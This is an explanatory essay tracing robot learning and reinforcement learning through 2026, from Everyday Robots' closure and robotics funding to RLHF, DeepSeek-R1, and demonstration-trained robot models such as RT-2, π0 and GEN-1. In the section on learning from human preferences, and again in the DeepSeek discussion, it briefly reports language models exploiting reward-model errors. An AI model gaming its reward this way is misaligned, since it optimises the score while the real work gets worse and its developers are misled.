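Everyday Robots is harder to classify. It came out of X, Alphabet's laboratory for long-shot projects, and had been a separate subsidiary for just over a year. Its staff of more than 200 had taught over 100 wheeled, one-armed robots to wipe cafeteria tables, sort rubbish and open doors. The robots learned from human demonstrations, each other's experience and simulation, so this was a serious attempt at the general robot learning that had excited people in the 2010s.

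On January 20, 2023, Alphabet announced about 12,000 layoffs, 6% of its workforce. Its Everyday Robots subsidiary was one of the few projects cut entirely. The robots cleaned Alphabet's offices but never went on sale. *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs* (Wessling, 2023) cites a former employee who told Wired that the team could not decide whether it was doing advanced research or building a product. *Alphabet’s layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria* (Morris, 2023) describes the closure as part of severe cost-cutting that also required some Google employees to share desks.

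X's own page, *Everyday Robots*, describes the same event as a graduation. It says the technology moved into what is now Google DeepMind's robotics group in January 2023 and that the hardware still supports research there. That is a generous description of a closure during mass layoffs, and Alphabet did not disclose how many of the 200 kept their jobs. But a company spokesperson told Wired at the time that part of the team and some of the technology would join Google's existing robotics projects. Alphabet therefore continued at least some of the research after giving up the business, unlike OpenAI, which ended its robotics research but kept the researchers. Counting both simply as closed robotics teams would overstate how much robot-learning work ended.

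### Causes inside and outside the field

OpenAI decided to leave robotics in October 2020 because of a judgement about data and the success of language models. A general downturn cannot explain the decision, since interest rates were close to zero at the time and start-up investment was about to boom.

The cuts of 2022 and 2023 came in a much harsher economy. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to over 5% in 2023. Higher rates reduce the value today of companies whose profits are far in the future. A $100 million profit ten years away is worth about $91 million today at 1% interest, but only $61 million at 5%. Venture funding across all industries fell to $248.4 billion in 2023, the lowest since 2017, according to CB Insights figures in Foley & Lardner's *What to Expect for Venture Capital in 2024* (2024). The venture firm F-Prime, which invests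 in robotics, argues in *From Surge to Sobriety* (2024) that the downturn hit robotics especially hard because robots take so many resources to build.

Robotics companies also stopped raising money by merging with SPACs, which are listed shell companies set up to take private companies public. These mergers made up 47% of the robotics company sales and listings that F-Prime counted in 2021, and none of those it counted in 2023. Of the 46 companies that had gone public since 2019, only eight were still independent and worth more than $250 million at the end of 2023.

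Self-driving cars, which attracted around 70% of robotics venture money in 2019, were a large problem specific to robotics. F-Prime's *State of Robotics in 2024* (2024) attributes the sector's troubles to putting technological ambition ahead of commercial viability. After years of funding development, investors still had few vehicles earning money. These troubles were largely separate from the failure of robot arms to learn general skills, although self-driving cars also depend on machine learning.

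Before 2023, language models probably drew people away from robotics and RL more than they drew away venture money. Ashvin Nair, for example, moved from robot learning to OpenAI, and Joseph Suarez lists lost talent as one cause of RL's decline. Nobody seems to have measured how many others moved. By 2023 language-model companies were also competing for investors, since AI was one of the few areas where start-up funding held up.

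### The funding record

No single source covers venture investment in robotics consistently for the whole period. ABI Research, which excludes self-driving vehicles, is useful for the early years, and its *The Global Robotics VC Investment Hit US$5.7 Billion in 2021* (2022) extends the series by a year. F-Prime starts from the PitchBook database and includes self-driving vehicles. Its *State of Robotics* (2024) gives worldwide totals, while its *State of Robotics* (2025) covers the Americas, Europe and Israel. PitchBook's own count, in Javaheri's *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (2026), has a segment for defence but none for self-driving cars. Crunchbase News' *Robotics Funding Remains Robust As Startups Seek To Expand Robots’ Skills* (2024) uses data from another database, Crunchbase, as does TechCrunch's *Robotics funding saw another dip in 2023* (2023), which covers the United States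 alone.

Robotics venture funding, in billions of dollars:

| Source and coverage | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABI Research, world, without self-driving | 4.2 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 | – | – | – |
| F-Prime, world, with self-driving | – | 14.2 | 16.3 | 28.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | – |
| F-Prime, Americas, Europe and Israel, with self-driving | – | – | 12.5 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
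| The same, minus self-driving | – | – | 4.3 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| PitchBook (Javaheri), world, no self-driving car segment | – | 4.2 | 4.7 | 13.3 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Crunchbase News | – | – | – | 14.7 | – | 6.9 | 7.5 (projected) |
| TechCrunch, United States | – | – | 3.4 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 2.7 (to early November) | – |

Every funding series that continues past 2021 falls from that year's peak, but by different amounts. By 2023, F-Prime's worldwide total had dropped by 62% and the Crunchbase figure by 53%. PitchBook's had dropped by only 23%, with its low point in 2022. Self-driving explains much of the difference. In the Americas, Europe and Israel, it accounts for about 70% of the decline between 2021 and 2023. Excluding self-driving, funding fell by about a third and was still well above its 2020 level.

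PitchBook's own series may understate both the money raised in earlier years and the fall after 2021. It includes no more than five sales or stock-market listings of robotics companies in any year before 2025, while F-Prime counted 36 in 2021 alone. PitchBook's list therefore seems to consist mostly of companies that are still private. If so, it leaves out money raised in earlier years by companies that have since been bought or gone public.

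The choice of which companies to count can even reverse a trend. ABI Research's funding figures fall by nearly a third between 2019 and 2021, while PitchBook's triple. A much broader ABI Research study, which also covered acquisitions, put the 2019 total at $46 billion (*After Amassing a Record US$46 Billion In 2019 Funding*, 2020). For 2023, The Robot Report's *Robotics investments top $749M in December 2023* puts the total at about $12.9 billion, nearly twice the Crunchbase figure. Figures for recent years also tend to rise as databases add deals that were reported late. F-Prime's 2024 edition put 2023 funding in the Americas, Europe and Israel at $7.4 billion, and the next year's edition raised it to $8.6 billion.

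The recovery in 2024 depended on a few very large deals. A $5.6 billion round for a self-driving company and a $1.5 billion round for a defence company made up 38% of F-Prime's total that year. Total funding more than doubled, but early-stage funding, in rounds of $2.5 million to $15 million, fell by 25%. During the slump, investors had cut these rounds much less sharply than later ones. A founder looking for a first few million dollars may therefore have found 2024 harder than 2023.

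Robots meant to learn general skills hardly appear in these totals. Investment in F-Prime's category for humanoids and robotic foundation models (large pretrained models meant to control many kinds of robot) was close to zero in 2020 and 2021, $0.2 billion in 2022 and $0.1 billion in 2023, then jumped to $1.8 billion. The category requires generative AI, so F-Prime probably counted earlier robot-learning companies elsewhere. Even so, general-purpose robots had so little venture capital that it could hardly have collapsed after 2018. Much of the most ambitious work took place inside Google and OpenAI, whose internal budgets are not in any of these series.

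### Public money

In the United States, the clearest sign of a retreat was the end of the National Robotics Initiative, a research programme that several federal agencies had shared since 2011. The National Science Foundation's *NRI Sunset Announcement* of 2022 reports that the programme spent over $250 million on more than 300 projects. The Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024) noted that the robotics caucus in Congress had also been inactive since May 2019, and concluded that robotics was "no longer a US national priority".

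The foundation's total of $250 million over 12 years was fairly small, averaging about $21 million a year. The last call for proposals, in 2021, offered $14.1 million, according to HigherGov's *National Robotics Initiative 3.0* (2021). The roadmap gives the programme's early budget as over $100 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with the foundation's total. The foundation had also just created a replacement, Foundational Research in Robotics, which accepts proposals on the same topics. Its announcement does not give a budget, so it is unclear whether federal support for robotics research fell.

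The roadmap's contributors stood to gain from more funding, but their complaint was partly about organization. They said agencies were making smaller, largely uncoordinated investments and often rejected good proposals for not fitting a particular programme. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month* (2026) similarly attributes the American problem to how funding is spread rather than to a lack of it.

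### Papers and conferences

Paper counts from the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), the field's main specialist meeting, show no sign that people left robot learning in large numbers. Submissions rose from 408 in 2021 to 504 in 2022, stalled at 498 in 2023 and reached 671 in 2024, according to Paper Copilot's *CoRL statistics*. Hugging Face's *CoRL Papers* shows 165 published papers in 2020, 201 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Papers lag behind careers, but a large departure around 2020 should have been visible in these counts by 2023 or 2024.

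Robot-learning researchers also kept using RL. Paper Copilot's *CORL 2022 Venue Overview* lists RL as a keyword for 22 of the 197 accepted papers, counting both spellings, and imitation learning for 17. Its *CORL 2024 Venue Overview* lists 37 for RL and 35 for imitation learning. Imitation learning was catching up, but RL was growing too. Keywords are a crude measure, because many authors choose narrower terms or list both methods.

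RL researchers held the first Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2024 at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where much of the modern field began. It drew 550 people and accepted 115 of nearly 300 submitted papers. UMass Amherst quotes Scott Niekum, one of the organizers, as wanting a smaller, more focused conversation than the huge AI events with over 15,000 attendees. The turnout suggests that the field had not collapsed. The sponsors included Google DeepMind, Amazon and Boston Dynamics, so large companies were still interested. But researchers may have wanted their own conference partly because work on language models had crowded out their own at the general ones.

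These figures are good support for Kamyar Azizzadenesheli's view, given in a February 2022 TWIML AI interview, that RL looked slow only by comparison with computer vision and language. He saw RL converging with robotics and control theory, and the papers he recommended included one on the ANYmal robot walking over rough ground and one on a drone flying at high speed outdoors. If RL grows by 10% a year while the rest of AI grows by 40%, RL's share of AI research halves in about three years, even if nobody leaves the field.

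But this cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI stopped its robotics research and funding fell after 2021. Growth in the number of papers is also compatible with Suarez's complaint that fewer of them were lasting breakthroughs.

### Did these years count as a winter?

Robotics did not lose funding over the period as a whole. In nearly every data series that covers the later years, funding peaked in 2021, in the middle of the supposed slump. Funding did fall in 2022 and 2023, but most of the drop was in self-driving cars, and venture funding of every kind fell at the same time. Comparable figures for reinforcement learning do not exist, because most of its funding came through university grants and company laboratories.

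People left some of the most visible teams, and hundreds lost their jobs in the cuts of 2022 and 2023. The available evidence suggests that the research community did not shrink. Researchers may still have become less experienced on average or moved to less ambitious work, but neither change would show up in counts of papers.

Robots improved steadily at walking and drone racing but slowly at general manipulation. It is unclear how much progress RL research made on games and simulated bodies.

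Expectations fell further than funding or interest did. In 2017 OpenAI hoped that self-generated data and RL would take robots very far, but by 2021 the man who had led that work recommended human operators and supervised learning. Investors also lowered their expectations for self-driving cars and service robots. Funding and interest did not collapse across robotics or RL as a whole, so these years were not a full AI winter. The term "mini-winter" does fit what happened to the narrower belief that robots would acquire general skills mainly through their own trial and error. OpenAI had stopped funding work based on that belief by the end of 2020.

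## 2022 to 2026: reinforcement learning returns through language models

About two years after OpenAI stopped robotics research, RL reached a mass audience through ChatGPT. A pretrained language model predicts the next word, so it may not answer a question well. For example, a model trained on many exam papers may respond to one question by writing another. OpenAI used RL to correct this.

### Learning from human preferences

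Nobody can write a formula that scores how helpful an answer is, so the reward has to come from people. Researchers had developed a way of doing this in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 in three steps:

1. People wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers in this set.
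2. Contractors ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and RL adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

The usual way to turn rankings into a reward is to give answers A and B scores r_A and r_B, and to adjust the scores until this formula matches people's choices:

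P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point higher, people should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88% of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new answers without further human work.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Imitation explains part of the improvement, but InstructGPT also won 73% of comparisons with a model that had only imitated demonstrations. The RL run took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

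OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods in 2022. This did little to improve RL's reputation at first. In an undated post, the speech-recognition company Deepgram still called RL's recent development "halting", while noting that ChatGPT depended on it.

RL's role was also limited because a reward model is an imperfect guess at what people want. Ouyang's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. If training goes on too long, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The Chinese company DeepSeek later recorded a run in which the reward kept rising while the language model got worse at programming contests.

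### Rewards that a computer can check

A maths problem with a known answer avoids this trouble, since a simple program can check the model's answer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which used RL to improve its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 scored among the top 500 US students on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. The model's performance improved with more RL and with more time to think. But *o1 a technical primer* observes that OpenAI said little about the training.

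DeepSeek published a full recipe in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a model with 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave it no worked examples. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its reasoning.
2. A program gave each answer a reward for being correct, by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code it contained. A smaller program checked that the reasoning and the answer were in the right format.
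3. The software compared each reward rᵢ with the rewards for the other answers to the same question.
4. Training made the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and those in worse ones less likely, with limits on how far the model could change at once.

The comparison in step 3 uses the formula

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation)

If the reward depends only on correctness and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from the question. Averaging over the group replaces the critic that many RL algorithms need.

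After 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, this model, called R1-Zero, had improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. Its reasoning grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although the training did not specifically reward either. The score jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, so part of the improvement came from allowing longer reasoning.

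R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated between training on examples and RL. The last three columns below show stages of R1's training.

| Test | R1-Zero (RL only) | After a few thousand examples | After RL on reasoning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
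| Codeforces programming rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 43.2% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 49.2% |

The examples came from R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another model had rewritten to be clearer. Imitation therefore worked well once RL had produced correct solutions to imitate. Training R1-Zero and R1 cost about $294,000 at $2 per processor-hour, not counting the base model.

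R1 may have picked up some of its reasoning from OpenAI's models, because the web pages used to train its base model included many answers written by those models. But the researchers also applied RL to a small mathematical model released before o1, and it scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version of the same model. Copied reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation for these results.

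R1 was the turning point for RL research in 2025. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025) reports one researcher's view that almost all of that year's work on RL for language models might have been inspired by R1. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called RL with checkable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). As of late 2026, it is a standard part of how leading companies train their models, after pretraining and alongside learning from preferences. Slides from a Stanford (2026) course on deep RL trace this line of work from o1 and R1 to GPT-5.5. The companies don't disclose how they divide their computing between pretraining and RL, so outsiders can't tell which uses more.

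### Why pretraining makes rewards easier to find

The same basic method needed enormous amounts of trial and error in 2018. The main difference now is that a pretrained model gets some answers right before reinforcement learning begins.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 86% of the time solves the problem in about 5% of its attempts (0.86²⁰). In 64 attempts, it produces about 3 correct solutions on average and has a 4% chance of producing none. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts is about 1 in 16,000, so training almost surely has no correct solution to reinforce.

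Progress also speeds up once it begins. If RL raises the better model's accuracy on each step from 86% to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time.

DeepSeek's failures fit this explanation. Guo and colleagues first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which wrote longer and more repetitive answers without improving much on the AIME. Models with 32 billion or more did improve. The small mathematical model also had only 7 billion parameters, however, so the benefit of RL probably depends on how often a model succeeds at the start, not on its size alone. A weaker model can also learn from solutions that a stronger one has already found. RL took a 32-billion-parameter model to 47.0% on the AIME, but a model of the same size trained to imitate R1's solutions reached 72.6%.

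Turing Post (2025) describes two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether RL teaches a model anything new or just makes it more consistent. In one, researchers at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had a great many attempts.

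For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after RL it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only one of them.

Researchers at Microsoft and Peking University replied that a base model given enough attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which is a fair objection for maths problems whose answer is a single number. When the researchers also required the reasoning to be correct, RL-trained models outperformed the base models and solved some problems that the base models did not. Both studies still suggest that RL mostly builds on what models learn in pretraining, so a model with no useful starting skill would gain little.

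### Why robots do not get the same benefit

The R1-Zero run averaged about seven attempts a second over 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. At 30 seconds per attempt, a single robot arm would need five years to make as many. About 220 arms working nonstop could match the pace, and a large company could afford them, so the arms themselves are not the biggest obstacle.

Most of the difficulty in applying RL to robots still lies in resetting the scene and judging the result of each attempt. A language model can restart a question instantly, and a failed answer uses only computing time. Robots also have no equivalent of the web's text, so a new policy tends to start with a much lower success rate. Researchers apply RL to pretrained robot models to try to raise that rate.

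Software engineering lies in between. Guo and colleagues used little RL on real software problems because running the tests took too long, and R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek's previous model. Other developers dealt with the delay by running more tests at once. Alibaba trained its Qwen3-Coder model with more than 20,000 environments in parallel, according to Turing Post. Robotics developers can copy a physical environment such as a kitchen that many times only in a simulator, which gets some of the physics wrong.

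### Did language models end the RL slump?

There is strong evidence that RL has recovered, both in its results and in the number of people working on it. In 2018 RL had few uses outside games, and it now improves products that many people use. Turing Post reports that in 2025 dozens of new RL algorithms could appear in a single week. Spending is harder to measure because companies do not separate RL from the rest of their training budgets, but they have made it a standard stage of training, so they are almost certainly spending money on it.

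The RL that returned was mostly a simple form. DeepSeek tried the kind of tree search that AlphaGo had used, but found that text offered too many possible continuations. It also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, which was difficult to do reliably and gave the model something else to exploit. It settled on rewarding only the finished answer. Much of the work on raising Atari scores therefore contributed little to this recovery. Other research from the boom years did contribute. Learning from preferences and PPO both date from 2017. InstructGPT was trained with PPO, and DeepSeek's method is a simplified version of PPO.

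The recovery also followed the order Wojciech Zaremba had recommended in 2021, with pretraining before other techniques. It did not revive the hope that a robot could learn general skills from its own trial and error.

### Sutton's objection

Rich Sutton thinks language models are the wrong starting point. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He also said they have no real goal, so nothing defines a right action and their knowledge cannot serve as a first guess at the truth. The host replied that pretraining lets a model get answers right some of the time, which RL can then reinforce. Sutton disagreed, saying maths is a special case because its consequences can be computed, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

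Sutton's complaint about goals applies to pretraining, but less well to the training that follows. He defines the right action as the one that earns reward, and DeepSeek's checking program supplies a reward. His other complaint is harder to answer. In a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he pointed out that a model's weights never change once people are using it. He and his former student Khurram Javed believe that the world is too complex for any training set or simulator to cover, and that a system must therefore keep learning wherever it is. Javed said that any amount of pretraining is fine, as long as learning continues afterwards.

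Javed accepts that the coding company Cursor already does a limited version of this. Cursor collects data from many users and updates its model in batches, so a single user cannot teach the model something specific. Updating on single examples tends to erase what a network has already learned. Sutton and Javed propose giving every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and regularly adding new random units. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop such methods, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. They have not yet shown that these methods work at the scale of a large language model.

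Sutton had already made an exception for mathematics, so AI's rapid progress there during 2026 does not refute him. Software is a better test, because a model working on it has to respond to unexpected errors. In January, Wiblin (2026) reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that many people saw a big improvement in how well models worked on their own. Wiblin thought that if the improvement lasted, it would be because Anthropic had trained its models on such tasks. Models have since become able to finish long software jobs, so frozen weights have not prevented useful work outside mathematics. But people still had to choose and build the training tasks, which is the bottleneck Javed describes. His point applies more strongly to robots, because their motors wear and their surroundings differ from one home to the next.

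### Is it too inefficient?

Karpathy has called RL "terrible", though better than what came before. His complaint, an old one, is that training rewards the wrong turns in a solution that reaches the correct answer, just as AlphaGo's self-play rewarded the blunders in a won game. He compares learning this way to sucking supervision "through a straw". A person would go back over the solution and work out which parts had helped.

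Each attempt provides very little information. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides 0.29 bits on average, even if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Pretraining on a text of the same length provides 10,000 correct next tokens. According to Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that RL of this kind may use computation only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining. The estimate is rough, because the companies keep the relevant numbers secret, and a bit about whether a solution works may be more useful than a bit about which word comes next.

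Wiblin adds that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think, which gets expensive quickly. However, the effects of RL and longer thinking are difficult to separate, because RL taught R1-Zero to use the extra time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without such training, scored 9.3% on the AIME. Taking the most common of 64 answers, which uses far more computation, raised its score only to 13.4%.

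Wiblin's evidence on transfer is more damaging. Many people had hoped that training on maths and code would also make models good at tasks with no simple check, such as organizing an event, but in 2025 this mostly did not happen. R1-Zero showed the same weakness on a small scale, excelling at maths but following instructions less than half the time.

These problems led many forecasters to expect slower progress in 2026. Wiblin was not sure they were right, because companies had always found something else to scale up when returns from one method shrank. Progress remained fast in 2026, so inefficient RL has been expensive but has not held language models back much. Adding processors does not make up for this inefficiency as easily in robotics. A robot arm that makes one attempt every 30 seconds and succeeds 5% of the time would gain at most about 820 bits a day from a simple success-or-failure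 signal, roughly enough to store one sentence of plain text.

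## 2022 to 2026: robots learn from demonstrations, then from practice

A demonstration gives a robot much more to learn from than a success-or-failure signal does. If a person spends 30 seconds picking up a cup by remote control while software records the arm's movements 50 times a second, the recording contains 1,500 examples of what to do next. Since 2022, most progress in robot manipulation has started from such recordings. Robots have since begun to improve on the demonstrations through practice, which has brought RL back as a second stage of training.

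### Copying people, and how small errors grow

Each example in a recording pairs an observation o (camera images and joint positions) with the person's action a, and often with an instruction ℓ such as "pick up the cup". Training adjusts the policy's weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples, and π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ, ℓᵢ) is the probability the policy assigns to the action the person took. An action with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Language models use the same kind of loss in pretraining.

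A policy can match the recordings closely and still fail on the robot. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up that trains general models for robots, explains why in its post *π∗0.6* (2025). When the policy puts the gripper slightly off target, the cameras show a scene a little different from any in the recordings. The next error is then likely to be larger, and the errors build up until the robot drops what it is holding. Skilled operators rarely get into such situations, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

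In the worst case, a policy has a small chance ε of making a mistake at each of T steps and never recovers from the first one. When εT is small, the expected number of steps it spends off course is about

εT²/2

A policy that recovers from every mistake within one step spends an average of only εT steps off course, where ε is the chance of a mistake at each step and T is the number of steps in the task. With one mistake per 10,000 steps on average, that is 0.15 steps of a 1,500-step task. A policy that makes mistakes at the same rate but never recovers spends about 110 steps off course, and more than 400 if the task is twice as long. This is why imitation can work well for a quick grasp and badly for making coffee.

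### Predicting several actions at once

One way to reduce the problem is action chunking, in which the policy outputs a short sequence of actions instead of one. With chunks of 50, the 30-second task above needs 30 decisions instead of 1,500, so the policy has fewer chances to drift. Chunks also help when demonstrators pause. The camera image is the same before and after a pause, so a policy that chooses one action at a time may never start moving again.

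In 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere tested this with ALOHA, a low-cost pair of robot arms that copy the movements of a second pair held by an operator. Lengthening the chunks from 1 action to 100 raised average success from 1% to 44% in one set of comparisons. After about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the physical arms succeeded 80 to 90% of the time at jobs such as slotting in a battery.

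However, the robot cannot react to anything new until the chunk ends. Large models also take noticeable time to compute the next chunk, so the arm may have to wait. Real-Time Chunking, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes, plans the next chunk while the current one is running. It holds fixed the actions that will run before the new chunk is ready, then fills in the rest so that the two chunks join smoothly.

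Another difficulty is that people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimize its average squared error will aim for the middle and hit the bottle. Diffusion policies avoid this by using the method behind many image generators. During training, software adds random noise to recorded action sequences, and the network learns to remove it. To act, the network starts with pure noise and removes it over several steps, which produces a path to the left or the right. Researchers at Columbia University, the Toyota Research Institute and MIT introduced the approach in 2023 and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 12 tasks.

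Many newer models use a close relative called flow matching. For a recorded chunk a, random noise z and a number w between 0 and 1, the software forms the mixture

x = (1 − w)·z + w·a

and trains the network to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. To act, the network starts with fresh noise at w = 0 and follows its own predictions in small steps until w reaches 1.

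Together, such changes can matter as much as a better model. OpenVLA, a freely available robot model, succeeded at 76.5% of the tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. A new recipe that included chunks and continuous actions raised this to 97.1% and made the model 26 times faster, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*. The recipe changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from chunking.

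### Google's RT-1 and RT-2

Google had relied on trial and error for its robot arms in 2018, but it turned to imitation for RT-1, announced in December 2022. Operators spent 17 months using 13 machines from Everyday Robots to record about 130,000 demonstrations of more than 700 instructions, mostly moving everyday objects around office kitchens. Google then tested RT-1 and rival methods in more than 3,000 trials. RT-1 succeeded 97% of the time on instructions from its training data and 76% of the time on new ones. The new instructions combined familiar actions with familiar objects, so this was a fairly mild test of generality.

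Google built RT-2, from July 2023, on models it had already trained on images and text from the web, the largest of which had 55 billion parameters. Engineers divided the range of each arm movement into 256 steps and wrote every action as a short string of numbers, so the model could output a movement the same way it output a sentence. In about 6,000 trials, it succeeded 62% of the time with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, compared with 32% for RT-1. It could also use knowledge that was not in the robot data, such as when it chose a toy dinosaur after being asked to pick up the extinct animal.

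The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls this the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. The comparison works well for understanding instructions but less well for movement, because RT-2 learned no physical skill that was missing from its robot data. It could not fold a shirt, for example, whereas GPT-3 could attempt translation and trivia without special training.

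Pooling data was one way to cover more skills. In October 2023, Google and 20 other institutions released Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded attempts by 22 types of robot. Wojciech Zaremba had proposed recording about that many two years earlier, though these came from many laboratories with different goals. Several laboratories with small datasets tested a version of RT-1 trained on the pooled data, and it succeeded 50% more often on average than the methods they had developed for their own robots. On robots that already had large datasets, the pooled data did not improve this small model, but it did improve a version of RT-2, a larger model. On skills that appeared only in another robot's data, the RT-2 version's success rate rose from about 27% to 76%. This was good evidence that one robot can learn from another's data if the model is large enough.

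### How an image and an instruction become movement

Sergey Levine, who had led Google's grasping experiments, and several people behind the RT models founded Physical Intelligence in 2024. The company released its first general model, π0, that October. It had trained π0 on Open X-Embodiment and about 10,000 hours of its own robot data, which covered 7 types of robot and 68 tasks. According to the company, an operator can either give π0 a written instruction or train it further for a demanding job.

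Models like RT-2 and π0 are known as vision-language-action models (VLAs). Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how a later model in the π0 series, π0.6, controls a pair of arms:

1. Three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist, supply images. The model also receives the joint positions and an instruction, such as "make me an espresso".
2. A vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters processes these inputs and writes the next step in words, for example "pick up the coffee cup".
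3. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the larger model's internal representations. It uses flow matching to turn random noise into a chunk of joint angles and gripper commands.
4. The arms carry out these commands at 50 per second, and the cycle repeats. The model updates the written step less often than the movements.

The action expert has 860 million parameters of its own. During training, errors in its movements do not change the larger network. This is meant to preserve the larger network's knowledge of images and language. The larger network instead learns about movement by predicting actions as discrete tokens.

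π0.5, released in April 2025, tested whether such a model could work in a home it had never seen. Its training included about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots in around 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The company then sent it into new kitchens and bedrooms to put away dishes and tidy up. As the number of training homes rose to about 100, its performance approached that of a model that had also trained in the test homes. The robot still made plenty of mistakes, but moving to an unfamiliar room no longer defeated it. OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand, by contrast, had worked only in its own cage.

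### GEN-0 and the claim of a scaling law

The start-up Generalist AI is relying on far more data. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings, with another 10,000 hours added each week. That total is 27 times the amount of robot data Physical Intelligence had collected for π0. The recordings come mainly from people wearing low-cost devices as they work in homes, warehouses and factories, so Generalist does not need a robot for every hour of data.

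The company's main claim is that more data improves the model at a predictable rate. After further training on a given task, the error in predicting the next action follows

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of recordings used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each task. A developer could use the formula to estimate how much data a target would require. The value of α matters enormously. If it were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by 21%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much. If it were 0.5, four times as much would be enough to halve it.

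Model size mattered too. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist suggests that earlier researchers missed this because they lacked the data and models needed to see it.

Because errors compound, two policies that predict recorded actions equally well may behave very differently on a robot, so a law for prediction error cannot be treated as a law for success. Generalist partly addresses this with tests on physical robots in which the evaluators did not know which model they were watching. More pretraining led to higher success when each model had only 5.6 hours of further data. The best models reached 99% on some tasks, but they had trained on more than 550 hours of additional data. The robot tests support the direction of the trend more strongly than the exact formula.

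### GEN-1 and its 99%

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, which it had pretrained on more than half a million hours of recordings from people and none from robots. It then needed only about one hour of robot data for each task. Generalist reports average success of 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. Those averages match the three tasks for which it gives separate figures:

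| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

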